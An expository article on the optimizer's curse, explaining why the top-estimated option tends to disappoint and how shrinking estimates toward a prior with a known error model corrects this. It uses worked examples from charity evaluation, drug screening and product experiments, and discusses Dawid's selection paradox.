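# Shrinking value estimates to correct the optimizer's curse, and why this needs a known error model

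## Why the option that looks best tends to disappoint

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate. It affects anyone who picks the top-scoring option and expects to receive that score, whether a company comparing investments, a charity evaluator ranking programmes, or software searching for the plan with the highest predicted value. It happens even when the estimates are careful and honest. Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and traced it to selection itself. They also proposed pulling each estimate toward what one believed before the analysis, by an amount that depends on how large the analysis's errors are. This works well when somebody knows the size of those errors. Most of the difficulty lies in meeting that condition, especially for AI systems, which may have to rank options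 unlike any on which people have measured the systems' errors.

### True values, estimates and errors

Smith and Winkler wrote for decision analysts, who estimate what each option is worth, usually as an expected profit or expected utility, and recommend the option with the highest estimate. An option's true value, μ, is what it is really worth to whoever is choosing. Smith and Winkler think of it as the expected value an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. The value estimate, V, is the figure the actual analysis produces, and it equals the true value plus an error. Some error always remains, because a consulting study might cost $50,000 where the ideal one would cost millions.

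An option's true value is an average over its possible outcomes, so a drilling project with a true value of $10 million can still end in a dry hole. Luck of that kind evens out over many decisions, but the error in V is a mistake about the average itself.

An estimate V of a true value μ is unbiased if E[V | μ] = μ, meaning that if the analysis were repeated many times with the true value fixed, the estimates would average out to μ. Even if every estimate on a list is unbiased, the highest one may not be right on average. The simplest way to see why is to consider options that are all worth the same.

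### Three options worth nothing

Smith and Winkler begin with three options whose true values are all exactly 0. An analyst estimates each one, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the analyst recommends the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is positive unless all three errors are negative, so seven times in eight the recommended option looks better than it is. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who takes it at face value should expect the option to fall short of its estimate by 0.85.

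The expected shortfall is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors. If that is $2 million, the shortfall for three options is about $1.7 million, whatever value they share. The shortfall also grows with the number of options, since each one is another chance for an extreme error. It is 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For thirty options, Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a figure of about 2 from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook. The growth slows, so a thousand options would give only about 3.2, but it never stops if the errors are normally distributed.

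The result does not depend on normal errors or on equal true values. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a proof that takes one line. Let c be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The first step holds because b is truly best, so μ(b) is at least as large as μ(c). The second holds because c has the highest estimate, so V(c) is at least as large as V(b). The right-hand end averages zero over the possible errors, because the estimate for b is unbiased and b does not depend on the estimates. The left-hand end is the amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value, so this excess cannot be negative on average. The average is positive whenever some other option has a chance of getting a higher estimate than b.

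Equal true values are a kind of worst case, because the errors alone decide the ranking. Smith and Winkler therefore also gave the options true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, leaving the errors as they were. As Δ grows, the best option wins more often on merit, and luck contributes less to the winning estimate. However, the curse fades more slowly than their 2006 article reported. The article gave an expected shortfall of 0.22 at a separation of 1 and 0.05 at a separation of 2. After Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants noticed a problem, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected these figures to 0.54 and 0.21. The shortfall of 0.54 occurs even though the analyst picks the right option 73% of the time. A modest real difference between options therefore does not eliminate the curse, contrary to what the 2006 figures suggested.

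Errors cause less disappointment when the options share them. Suppose two equally good options each have an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen estimate overstates the true value by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overstatement is zero. For example, several plans for developing one oil field may all rest on the same guess about how much oil is in the ground. A bad guess distorts every forecast, but it does not help one plan beat another. Negatively correlated errors make the curse worse than independent errors do.

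### Disappointment and regret

When someone picks the top-ranked option, their disappointment is its forecast value minus its true value. Their regret is the true value of the option that was actually best minus the true value of the one they picked. Writers don't always distinguish the two terms (Ben-Haim's notes use "regret" for disappointment as defined here). *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of how firms pick the winner of a randomized experiment, points out that regret depends only on which option someone picks, not on its forecast. A manager who cuts every positive forecast by a fifth will be less disappointed but have the same regret, because the ranking doesn't change.

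In Smith and Winkler's example, disappointment is largest when all three options are worth 0, but regret is zero because no choice is wrong. At a separation of 1, the middle option has the highest estimate about 22% of the time, and choosing it gives up 1 unit of value relative to the best option. The worst option has the highest estimate about 5% of the time, and choosing it gives up 2 units, so the average regret is about 0.32. The fourth column below gives the results of the same calculation at other separations.

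| Separation between true values | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Disappointment, corrected | Regret | Right option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | any choice is right |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 92% |

Disappointment falls steadily as the options move apart. Regret rises first and then falls, because confusing nearly equal options loses little, and options that are far apart are rarely confused. The table also suggests what went wrong in 2006. Smith and Winkler attributed the mistake to an error in their simulation model and did not explain it further, but in each row the printed figure equals the corrected disappointment minus the regret. Comparing the winning estimate with the true value of the best option, instead of the chosen one, gives the same figure. If that was the error, it shows how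 easily disappointment and regret can be mixed up.

In its simplest form, the curse is no reason to choose differently. If the errors are independent and equally large, and nothing known beforehand favours one option over another, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, though its estimate tends to be too high. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator comparing 30 programmes whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, with estimation errors half that size. Over ten thousand runs, the top-ranked programme typically saved about 50 fewer lives per million dollars than estimated, an overestimate of roughly 25%. Yet it was truly the best of the thirty in slightly more than half of the runs, and usually among the best three in the rest. An evaluator in that position should still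 fund the top-ranked programme, but expect it to save fewer lives than estimated. But if some estimates are much noisier than others, the noisy options are overrepresented at the top of the list, and the ranking itself becomes unreliable.

### Relatives and forerunners

The best-known relative of the optimizer's curse is the winner's curse in auctions. The petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell described it in 1971 to explain why oil companies kept earning poor returns on the drilling leases they won. Bidders for a tract want the same oil but estimate the amount separately, and the one with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and overpay. Thaler (1988) recounts a classroom version in which students bid for jars worth $8.00 each. The average estimate was only $5.13, so the students as a group were too pessimistic, but the average winning bid was $10.01 and the winners lost about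 $2 each.

The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse both come from picking the highest of several uncertain estimates. In an auction, many people estimate the value of one thing, and the winner is harmed through the price, which rivals push up. The optimizer's curse requires only one person with estimates of many different things, and that person can be disappointed while still making a large profit. Its closest parallel is the milder form of the winner's curse that Thaler distinguishes, in which the winner makes money but less than expected.

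Writers on corporate finance had noticed the non-auction version well before it had a name. Smith and Winkler credit Brown's 1974 note on why revenue estimates for capital projects look biased once the projects are under way, and Harrison and March, who in 1984 called the gap between forecast and result "postdecision surprise". *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen, 1992) cites a survey of financial officers at Fortune 500 firms in which 80% thought that the revenue forecasts in project proposals were overstated. Of the officers, 37% attributed this to intent and 36% to inexperience. Both explanations may be true of some firms, but honest and competent staff would draw the same complaint if their bosses approved only the proposals with the best numbers.

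Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2007) reached the result independently in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, which they had submitted in October 2003. They imagined a country choosing between two methods of teaching mathematics, district by district. The planner estimates test scores under both methods in each district, picks the higher, and averages the chosen estimates to predict the national score. The prediction comes out too high, and averaging over many districts does not help, because the selection pushes the figure upward in every one of them. Gelman returned to the paper in July 2026, after a reader sent him titotal's post. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) writes that his group's paper had gathered three citations in almost twenty years, and that Smith and Winkler's was the better of the two, with a much stronger case for why the problem matters. He also explains that the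 optimizer in the name need not be making bad decisions, only expecting too much from them.

### Regression to the mean, priors and calibration

The optimizer's curse is more closely related to regression to the mean than to the auction effect, and regression to the mean also suggests how to correct it. When we measure many things with error, those with extreme measurements tend to look less extreme the second time. Rasmusen explains that a high profit estimate should make us think it more likely both that the project is above average and that the error was positive. Likewise, projects that look terrible are probably not quite so terrible, but managers turn those down and never find out, so the only surprises they get are bad ones. Regression to the mean assumes a population of projects with an average to regress to, whereas the one-line proof above shows that the curse holds for any fixed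 set of true values. To correct an estimate, and not just know that it is probably too high, we still have to say what it should move toward.

A prior supplies that. It is the probability distribution the decision maker assigns to the true values before seeing the estimates. Its mean m and standard deviation τ describe roughly what options of this sort are worth and how much they vary. It might come from records of past projects or from a senior manager's experience. In one of Rasmusen's examples, a firm's current policy is known to be worth 100, and new policies are worth 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 15. The average is below 100 because the firm has already done some searching, so its current policy is better than a random draw.

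The posterior mean is the expected true value after Bayes' rule combines the prior with the estimate. Suppose the firm's staff measure a new policy at 110, with errors whose standard deviation is also 15. When the prior and the errors are both normal, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the estimate and the prior mean. Here the weights are equal, so the policy's expected value is 100 and the firm should be indifferent between adopting it and keeping the current one. If the errors had a standard deviation of 5, the firm would be indifferent at a measurement of about 101, and if they had one of 40, at about 171. The decision depends on the size of the errors because the current policy's value is known and needs no correction. Where all the options are equally uncertain and share one prior, Rasmusen proves, for a broad class of bell-shaped and uniform distributions, that the posterior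 mean rises with the estimate, so the top-ranked option remains the best bet.

Forecasts are calibrated if they are right on average at every level, so that options forecast to be worth 10 are worth 10 on average. Unbiasedness is a different property, which requires that the estimates an analyst might produce for an option average out to its true value. In the example of the three worthless options, the estimates are unbiased but badly calibrated, because options with an estimate of 1 or −1 are all worth 0. Smith and Winkler point out that a decision maker knows the estimates but not the true values when choosing, so the forecasts need to be calibrated, not just unbiased.

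## How shrinking estimates toward a prior removes the bias

Smith and Winkler propose that decision makers "treat the results of the analysis as uncertain" and combine them with a prior before choosing. If the probabilities they use are right, they should expect no disappointment, however many options they choose from.

### The procedure

Smith and Winkler insert three steps between the analysis and the ranking:

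1. The decision maker states a prior for the true values of all the options. It covers what each is worth on average, how much the values vary, and whether they tend to be high or low together.
2. The decision maker states how accurate the estimates are. For any given true values, this error model gives the probability of every set of estimates that the analysis might produce.
3. When the estimates arrive, Bayes' rule combines them with the prior into a posterior distribution for the true values.
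4. The decision maker ranks the options by their posterior means, picks the highest, and uses that posterior mean as the forecast.

Standard decision analysis skips the first three steps and ranks the options by the estimates themselves. The first two steps are the hard ones because they require judgements that the analysis of the options doesn't supply, while the third is calculation.

### The normal case

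To keep the calculation short, suppose an option's true value μ has a normal prior with mean m and standard deviation τ, and its estimate V equals μ plus a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose also that all the true values and errors are independent, so each estimate is informative only about its own option.

Bayes' rule makes the posterior density of μ proportional to the prior density of μ times the density of V given μ:

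exp(−(μ − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)²/2σ²).

The two exponents add up to a quadratic in μ, so the posterior is another normal distribution. Its mean is at its peak, where the derivative of the combined exponent is zero:

(V − μ)/σ² = (μ − m)/τ².

Solving for μ gives

posterior mean = αV + (1 − α)m, where α = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The shrinkage factor α is the weight on the estimate, and 1 − α is the weight on the prior mean. When Rasmusen's firm measured a new policy at 110 and concluded that it was worth 100, it was applying this formula with a prior mean of 90 and an α of 0.5.

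Across many options of the same kind, the estimates have a variance of τ² + σ², where τ² comes from real differences between options and σ² from errors. So α is the share of that variance due to real differences. If α is 0.8 and an option's estimate is 10 above the prior mean, then on average 8 of those 10 units are real and 2 are error.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by τ² gives

α = 1/(1 + (σ/τ)²),

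which contains σ and τ only as a ratio. An error of $2 million is a small matter for oil fields whose values differ by $50 million, but it swamps the differences between shops whose values vary by $500,000. As titotal stresses, it would be wrong to discount options simply in proportion to their uncertainty. If one class of options has errors twice as large as another's, but its true values are also twice as spread out, both classes get the same α.

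| σ/τ | α | Forecast when the estimate is 100 above the prior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 94 above |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 80 above |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50 above |
| 2 | 0.20 | 20 above |
| 4 | 0.06 | 6 above |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1 above |

Because the ratio is squared, α falls quickly once the errors are larger than the real differences. From there on, making the errors ten times larger cuts α by a factor of almost 100.

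Real data can easily fall in the lower half of the table. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on improving a language model's prompts by testing variants and keeping the winners, applies this formula to its own results. The winners' measured gains compounded to 29.4%. But the variants' true effects had a mean of 1.02% and an estimated standard deviation of only 1.88%, while the typical measurement error was 3.05%. That makes α about 0.28, so we should expect a variant with a measured gain of 6% to deliver about 2.4%.

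Researchers at Meta use the same weighted average to correct the results of product experiments. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) sets the prior mean at zero, meaning no effect, and gives each experiment its own σ, so results from small, noisy experiments move further toward zero than results from large ones.

### Why no disappointment remains

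The proof that this works doesn't assume normal distributions or independent errors. Let V now stand for the whole list of estimates, and let F(i) = E[μ(i) | V] be the posterior mean of option i. Let k be the option with the highest posterior mean. The decision maker picks k and forecasts F(k), so their disappointment is F(k) − μ(k).

Consider one particular list of estimates. The list settles which option is k and what F(k) is, so the only thing still uncertain is the true value μ(k). The expected disappointment, given that list, is therefore

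E[F(k) − μ(k) | V] = F(k) − E[μ(k) | V] = F(k) − F(k) = 0.

This is true of every list that the analysis might produce, so it is also true on average over all of them.

The argument does not depend on k having the highest posterior mean. A decision maker who took the second-best option, or drew lots, would also have an expected disappointment of zero. The choice depends only on the estimates, and each forecast already takes all the estimates into account, so learning that an option was chosen gives no further reason to lower its forecast. Mudd and colleagues trace this view, that a posterior needs no separate correction for selection, to a 1994 paper by the statistician Dawid.

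Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean does not bring the bias back. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it should, because adjusting the estimates only produces a new batch of estimates. That would be true if the adjusted estimates had the same kind of errors as the originals. High original estimates tend to have positive errors, so choosing the highest tends to select an overestimate. Posterior means are also wrong, often by a lot, but options with high posterior means are no more likely to be overrated than options with low ones.

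That answer depends on the step in the proof that replaces E[μ(k) | V] with F(k). The decision maker calculates F(k) from a stated prior and error model, but their average disappointment over many decisions depends on the true values that actually accompany such estimates. The two averages are equal only if the stated probabilities match the real frequencies. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that goes through the proof line by line, calls this step a "subtle sleight-of-hand". It distinguishes the decision maker's expectation from the one "conducted by the universe after the decision". Ben-Haim makes the same complaint in his lecture notes, where he states Smith and Winkler's result and then asks where anyone is supposed to get the probability distributions.

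The blog post describes a puzzle that led to this step. Suppose a decision maker has almost no idea what the options are worth and therefore uses a very wide prior. Then α is close to 1, the posterior means are almost the same as the estimates, and the procedure amounts to picking the highest estimate and believing it. We know that this leads to disappointment, yet the proof implies that it should not.

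A formula helps here. Suppose n options share the same normal prior and the same σ, and the decision maker takes the highest estimate at face value. Let e be the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.85 for three options. The highest estimate lies above the prior mean by e√(τ² + σ²) on average, and a fraction 1 − α of that is luck, so the expected disappointment is

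e × σ²/√(τ² + σ²).

With three options and σ = 1, this is 0.85 if the options are all worth the same, 0.60 if τ is 1, and only 0.08 if τ is 10. So the proof is right about a wide prior if the true values really are that widely spread, because the best option is then usually far ahead of the others and errors rarely change which one is chosen. But if someone uses a wide prior only to express ignorance, and the options are in fact nearly equal, almost the whole curse remains. Wide priors are often used this way, so the post predicts that the Bayesian procedure will usually leave some of the bias in place.

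### An average over many choices

The guarantee holds on average over both the true values and the errors, not for each fixed set of true values. If the estimates for the three worthless options, with σ = 1, are shrunk using a prior with a mean of 0 and a τ of 1, the winning forecast falls from 0.85 to 0.42 on average. The option is still worth 0, so half of the disappointment remains. If that prior is accurate, three equal options are an unusual draw. In other draws, the best option is well ahead of the rest and its shrunken forecast is too low. The good and bad surprises cancel out over many choices.

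Mudd and colleagues use two examples to show when this kind of average is relevant. In the first, a company tests many different product changes and launches those that pass a preset bar. The true effects vary from change to change, so the shrunken forecasts for the launched changes are right on average. In the second, the company repeatedly tests a single change to its recommender system and estimates the effect only from the tests that passed the bar. There is just one true effect, and the company has thrown away the unfavourable evidence about it, so the posterior needs a further correction for how the company selected the tests.

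Data splitting gives an unbiased forecast for any fixed set of true values, and needs no prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains that an analyst with two independent, unbiased estimates of every option can pick the winner with the first set and forecast its value with the second. This works because luck in the first set has no effect on the errors in the second. But the choice uses only part of the data, so the analyst picks the wrong option more often. Berman and colleagues compared several corrections of this sort in simulated experiments and found that none was best for every purpose. They recommend picking the treatment with the highest uncorrected average to keep regret low.

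Shrinking uses all the data for both jobs, and with the right probabilities it also leads to the best choices on average. Smith and Winkler did not address this second property explicitly. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* has a short proof that compares shrinking with picking the highest estimate, and the argument extends to any other rule that uses the same estimates. Let j be the option that such a rule would pick. Given the estimates, the expected true value of k exceeds that of j by F(k) − F(j), which can't be negative because k has the highest posterior mean. So no rule that uses the same estimates does better on average. Choosing by posterior means also gives the lowest expected regret, because the true value of the best option doesn't depend on the rule. Like the first proof, this one assumes that the probabilities are right. If they are wrong, shrinking can lead to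 worse choices as well as bad forecasts.

### Well-studied and speculative charities

In titotal's simulation of 30 charity programmes, the true effects had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the errors had a standard deviation of 50. To make 15 of the programmes speculative, titotal then raised the standard deviation of their errors to 200. Their true effects still came from the same distribution, so they were as good on average as the 15 well-studied programmes.

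Over ten thousand runs, a speculative programme had the highest estimate 93% of the time. An evaluator who followed the estimates chose wrongly between the top speculative programme and the top well-studied one about 70% of the time. Ignoring the speculative programmes and funding the well-studied one with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as following the estimates across all programmes.

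titotal applied the correction with a prior mean of zero, which assumes that a programme does nothing unless the evidence suggests otherwise. The well-studied programmes have σ/τ = 0.5 and α = 0.8, while the speculative ones have σ/τ = 2 and α = 0.2. A well-studied programme with an estimate of 250 lives therefore gets a forecast of 0.8 × 250 = 200. A speculative programme with an estimate of 600 gets 0.2 × 600 = 120, so it falls behind the well-studied one. It would have needed an estimate of more than 1,000 to stay ahead.

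After shrinking, the evaluator picked a well-studied programme about 90% of the time and identified the better front-runner 75% of the time. The forecasts for the winners were as likely to be too low as too high.

The normal formula explains why the results flip so neatly. Estimates for the well-studied programmes have a standard deviation of √(100² + 50²), or about 112 lives. For the speculative programmes it is √(100² + 200²), or about 224, exactly twice as much. Since both groups are centred on zero, the highest estimate nearly always comes from the group with the wider spread. Multiplying by 0.8 and 0.2 turns the two spreads into 89 and 45, so now the well-studied group is twice as wide. (The ratio is the same in both cases, so in an exact calculation the well-studied programmes win 93% of the time after shrinking, slightly more often than titotal's round figure.)

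The same formula gives the average results for four ways of choosing, in lives saved per million dollars:

| Rule | Average forecast | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate of all 30 | 392 | 89 |
| Highest estimate among the speculative 15 | 388 | 78 |
| Highest estimate among the well-studied 15 | 194 | 155 |
| Highest posterior mean of all 30 | 157 | 157 |

Most of the benefit comes from no longer funding speculative programmes because of inflated estimates. Shrinking saves only about two more lives per million dollars than ignoring those programmes altogether, because their estimates are rarely high enough to justify funding them. It also can't do much to improve how often the evaluator picks the better programme. The best-looking well-studied programme is better than its speculative rival about 75% of the time, and when it isn't, the estimates seldom show it.

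titotal points out that this result depends on giving both kinds of programme the same distribution of true effects, so it doesn't show that evaluators should avoid speculative causes in general. If the speculative programmes' true effects had a standard deviation of 400 lives, as they might if a few were spectacular successes, their α would be 0.8 with the same errors as before. The programme with an estimate of 600 would then get a forecast of 480 and rank well ahead. An evaluator who had the right σ but the wrong τ would turn it down. titotal knew both numbers in the simulation because titotal chose them, but the post lists the obstacles to finding them out in real life.

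### When shrinking changes the choice

Smith and Winkler noted that the correction may change an analysis's recommendations as well as its forecasts. In the normal model, it changes only the forecasts when the options share the same m, τ and σ. The posterior means of two such options differ by α(V(1) − V(2)), which has the same sign as the difference between their estimates, so shrinking cannot reorder them.

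The noise is unequal whenever one option has a known value, like the current policy in Rasmusen's example. If one available programme is known to save 190 lives per million dollars, a well-studied alternative with an estimate of 250 is the better choice because its forecast is 200, but one with an estimate of 230 is not, because its forecast is only 184.

When the noise is unequal, shrinking moves the noisier estimate further toward the prior mean, lowering it if it is above the mean and raising it if it is below. If a well-studied programme and a speculative one both have an estimate of −100, meaning that each appears to cause 100 deaths, their forecasts are −80 and −20, and an evaluator forced to fund one of them should choose the speculative one. So shrinking gives weak evidence less weight, whether the evidence is favourable or not, rather than penalising uncertainty.

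Options can also swap places when their noise is equal but their priors differ. Suppose option 1 comes from a better class than option 2, so that its prior mean is higher, and both have the same σ and τ. Rearranging the formula shows that option 2 comes out ahead only if

V(2) − V(1) > (σ²/τ²) × (m(1) − m(2)).

If option 2's prior mean is 20 lives lower than option 1's, its estimate must be 5 lives higher to make up the difference when both options are as well studied as titotal's first group, and 80 lives higher when both are as speculative as the second group. The choice depends more on the decision maker's prior beliefs when the evidence is worse.

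Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* argued about whether the correction would ever change a real decision, and one replied by describing a game. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each has a number on it. For each of nine boxes, someone has rolled two twenty-sided dice, subtracted one from the other, and added the result to the true number of coins. The highest number on these nine is 60. The tenth box is labeled 50, which is exactly how many coins it contains. The reader advised taking the tenth box, then revealed that the other nine contained 45 coins each.

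The dice errors have a standard deviation of about 8. Suppose the player expects noisy boxes to contain 45 coins on average and treats the errors as roughly normal. The box marked 60 then has a posterior mean of 45 + 15α. This exceeds the 50 coins in the exact box only if α is more than one third, which requires the contents of noisy boxes to have a standard deviation τ of about 6 or more. The player should therefore take the box marked 60 if the contents typically vary by 10 coins, but the exact box if they vary by 3. The nine noisy numbers have a standard deviation of about 8.5, hardly more than the dice alone would produce, which suggests that the boxes differ very little and that the 60 is mostly luck.

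## What the correction has to know

The shrinkage factor τ²/(τ² + σ²) does not depend on the number of options. Suppose one evaluator compares three programmes, another compares three thousand, and each estimates the value of their top programme at 600. If they share a prior and an error model, their corrected estimates should also be the same. Many people find this hard to believe, since the best score out of three thousand seems to deserve more suspicion than the best out of three. Dawid's 1994 paper was about this puzzle, and the answer depends on how much people claim to know when they write down a prior.

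### Dawid's selection paradox

A Bayesian reaches the same conclusion about an option whether they picked it in advance or because it scored highest, since the posterior already takes all the data into account. Classical statisticians do adjust for selection, because they judge a method by how it performs over repeated experiments with the true values fixed. Rasines and Young (2020) explain in *Bayesian Selective Inference* that, oddly, the two approaches often produce nearly the same numbers. With a wide prior, the posterior mean is almost equal to the raw estimate, yet everyone agrees that the raw estimate of a winner is too high. Dawid attributed this problem to the choice of prior rather than to Bayes' rule.

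Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, retold the puzzle with drugs instead of Dawid's crop varieties. A laboratory tests ten compounds. The standard deviation is 1 for their true effects and 2 for the measurement errors, so α is 0.2. Senn simulated a thousand such tests, choosing a compound at random in half of them and the one with the highest measurement in the other half. He then fitted a line relating true effects to measured effects in each group. The slope was 0.19 for the random compounds and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher measurements and higher true effects, but a compound that measured 3 had a true effect of about 0.6 on average in either group.

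This works because the calculation treats the prior as known. A normal prior has a stated mean, standard deviation and bell shape, which together give the exact distribution of true effects in the population the compounds come from, so measurements of nine other compounds add nothing. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, drew true values from a normal distribution and tried to recover its shape. Samples of 10 and 100 gave a poor picture of it, and a sample of 1,000 gave only a fair one. An analyst with a normal prior therefore claims to know as much as if they had measured thousands of compounds almost perfectly. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, describes even wide priors as "infinitely informative about themselves", because they express ignorance about any one compound but still specify the distribution of the population exactly.

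If the prior is wrong, the errors may show up only among the selected estimates. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, simulated measurements of 100,000 genes, most of which had true effects close to zero. For each gene, he calculated a range that should contain the true effect 95% of the time. He then used a standard test to select 932 genes with extreme measurements. When he used the prior that had generated the effects, the ranges contained the true effect for 95% of those 932. He also tried a flat prior, which treats every value as equally likely and so does no shrinking. Its ranges contained the true effect for 95% of all the genes, but for only 65% of the 932. Checking the flat prior on a random sample of genes would therefore not have revealed the problem.

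Rasines and Young point out that when only high scorers get reported, a very wide prior amounts to a claim that the true values are probably large and luck hardly matters. Dawid similarly wrote in a comment on Senn's post that when people choose what to estimate after looking at the data, the sensitivity of their conclusions to the prior can be "enormously inflated".

### Options that resemble each other

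Senn then dropped the assumption that the true values are independent. Chemists often test families of compounds with similar structures, and if most of a family is useless, its best-looking member probably is too. In Senn's model, a family has its own average effect φ, and its members vary around that average:

φ ~ N(0, 1 − γ²) and μ(i) ~ N(φ, γ²),

where N(a, b) is a normal distribution with mean a and variance b. The two variances always add up to 1, so a compound tested alone gets the same forecast as before. The number γ² sets how much members of a family differ. If it is 1, the compounds are unrelated, and if it is 0, they all share one true value.

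In Senn's numerical example, the error variance σ² is 0.5, the top compound has an estimate of 3, and the others average 1. If the compounds are unrelated, the forecast for the top one is 3/1.5 = 2.00, however many others there are. If they share one true value, all n estimates measure the same thing, and the posterior mean is their sum divided by n + σ²:

(3 + (n − 1))/(n + 0.5).

This gives 1.60 for two compounds, 1.27 for five and 1.01 for a hundred. The forecast for the same estimate of 3 falls by half solely because of the analyst's beliefs about how the compounds are related.

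Relatedness can also raise the forecast. In this example, the forecast is 2.00 for any number of compounds when γ² is 0.5, and higher when γ² is larger. With a hundred compounds and γ² at 0.9, Senn's formula gives about 2.25. The other compounds average 1, which suggests that this family is better than the population average of 0, so the top estimate should move toward a point near 1. Family members also differ so much that most of the top compound's lead is probably real.

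Senn found this dependence "a little disturbing". γ² makes no difference to the forecast for one compound, but once the laboratory tests a second, the forecast may depend heavily on it. Results from a single family reveal little about how much families differ, so the analyst has to supply that from experience.

Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, describe the Bayesian immunity to selection as an artifact of priors that make the true values independent. This is true of the strangest part of the paradox, that the number and quality of the rivals don't matter. But Dawid is still right that once an analyst has all the estimates, knowing which one was highest adds nothing. Senn's formula uses the top estimate, the average of the others and their number, and it would give the same answer for a compound with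 an estimate of 3 that was not the highest, if the other two inputs were unchanged.

Senn imagines a laboratory that takes 200 measurements of a single treatment, splits them at random into ten sets of 20, and reports the set with the highest average. An analyst who had all ten averages could combine them, and the split would do no harm, but an analyst who sees only the highest needs to know that it was the highest of ten.

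Missing information can also make the correction too strong. Mudd and colleagues simulated a company that launches a product change only if it appears to improve two measures, such as clicks and revenue, but forecasts its effect on revenue from the revenue data alone. If changes that really increase clicks also tend to increase revenue, passing the clicks test is evidence that a change increases revenue. Forecasts that ignore this evidence are too low, and in the simulation the standard correction shrank the estimates too much, by a margin that grew as the link between the two effects got stronger.

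### The cost of a wrong error size

Now suppose that the true values and errors are independent and normal, and that all the options have a prior mean of 0 and the same τ and σ. The correct shrinkage factor is α, but the decision maker has the wrong σ and uses α′ instead. They forecast α′V(k) for the top option k, while options with that estimate are really worth αV(k) on average. Their expected disappointment is therefore

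(α′ − α) × E[V(k)].

Here E[V(k)] is the average highest estimate, which equals e√(τ² + σ²). σ is the true size of the errors, and e is again the average maximum of n standard normal draws. If α′ equals α, the disappointment is zero for any number of options, as Dawid's argument implies. If α′ is too large, the disappointment grows with the number of options, because the highest estimate keeps rising and the decision maker shrinks it too little.

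titotal's speculative charity programmes had τ = 100 and σ = 200, so the correct factor is 0.2. An evaluator who believes that these programmes are as well studied as the others will assume σ = 50 and use 0.8. The results, in lives saved per million dollars, depend on how many speculative programmes the evaluator compares:

| Number of programmes | Average highest estimate | Forecast with α′ = 0.8 | True value | Disappointment |
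|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 344 | 275 | 69 | 206 |
| 30 | 457 | 365 | 91 | 274 |
| 1,000 | 725 | 580 | 145 | 435 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,087 | 870 | 217 | 653 |

A wider search finds better programmes, but the forecast is always four times the true value, so the gap between the two grows as well. The correction would be perfect for well-studied programmes, but here it removes only a quarter of the disappointment the evaluator would have had without it.

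Assuming too large an error makes the forecast for the top-ranked programme too low. If σ is really 50 and the evaluator assumes 200, the top-ranked of thirty programmes is forecast to save 46 lives but saves 183. An evaluator who expects only 46 lives may decide not to fund the programme.

The noisier the estimates, the more accurately someone needs to know σ. Suppose they assume σ is half its true value. Forecasts above the prior mean are then only 5% too high if the true σ/τ is 0.25, but 60% too high if it is 1, 2.5 times the correct value if it is 2, and almost four times the correct value if it is 10. A rough guess is therefore good enough for options that people understand well, but it can make forecasts useless for poorly understood options, where the correction matters most.

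Mistakes about τ cause the same problem. An evaluator who correctly puts σ at 200 but wrongly puts τ at 400 will also use a factor of 0.8. The spread of the estimates doesn't settle which number is wrong, because it combines both. (With normal errors, at least, one factor is right for every estimate, whereas other error shapes may call for a different factor at each level.)

In a wide search, a wrong prior mean does less harm than a wrong α, because the error it causes doesn't grow with the number of options. If α is right but the decision maker uses m′ instead of the true mean m, every forecast is off by (1 − α)(m′ − m). An evaluator who thinks that speculative programmes save 50 more lives on average than they do, and shrinks with α = 0.2, gets forecasts that are 40 lives too high, whether there are three programmes or a million. Mudd and colleagues simulated a prior mean that was too low,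 leaving it at zero while they raised the experiments' real average effect. The standard correction did steadily worse, because it pulled large, real effects toward zero. The uncorrected estimates improved, because large effects don't need luck to pass a launch test.

### When a mistake also spoils the choice

Shrinking doesn't reorder options that have the same prior and the same error distribution. So if someone has to choose one of them, using the same wrong σ for all of them affects the forecast but not the regret.

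Often, though, an evaluator has other options for the money. Suppose one is a programme known to save 190 lives. With the wrong factor of 0.8, the evaluator would prefer the top-ranked of thirty speculative programmes about 99% of the time, expecting it to save around 365 lives when it would save around 91. The wrong σ doesn't change the order of the speculative programmes, but it puts the top one ahead of a programme that saves about twice as many lives.

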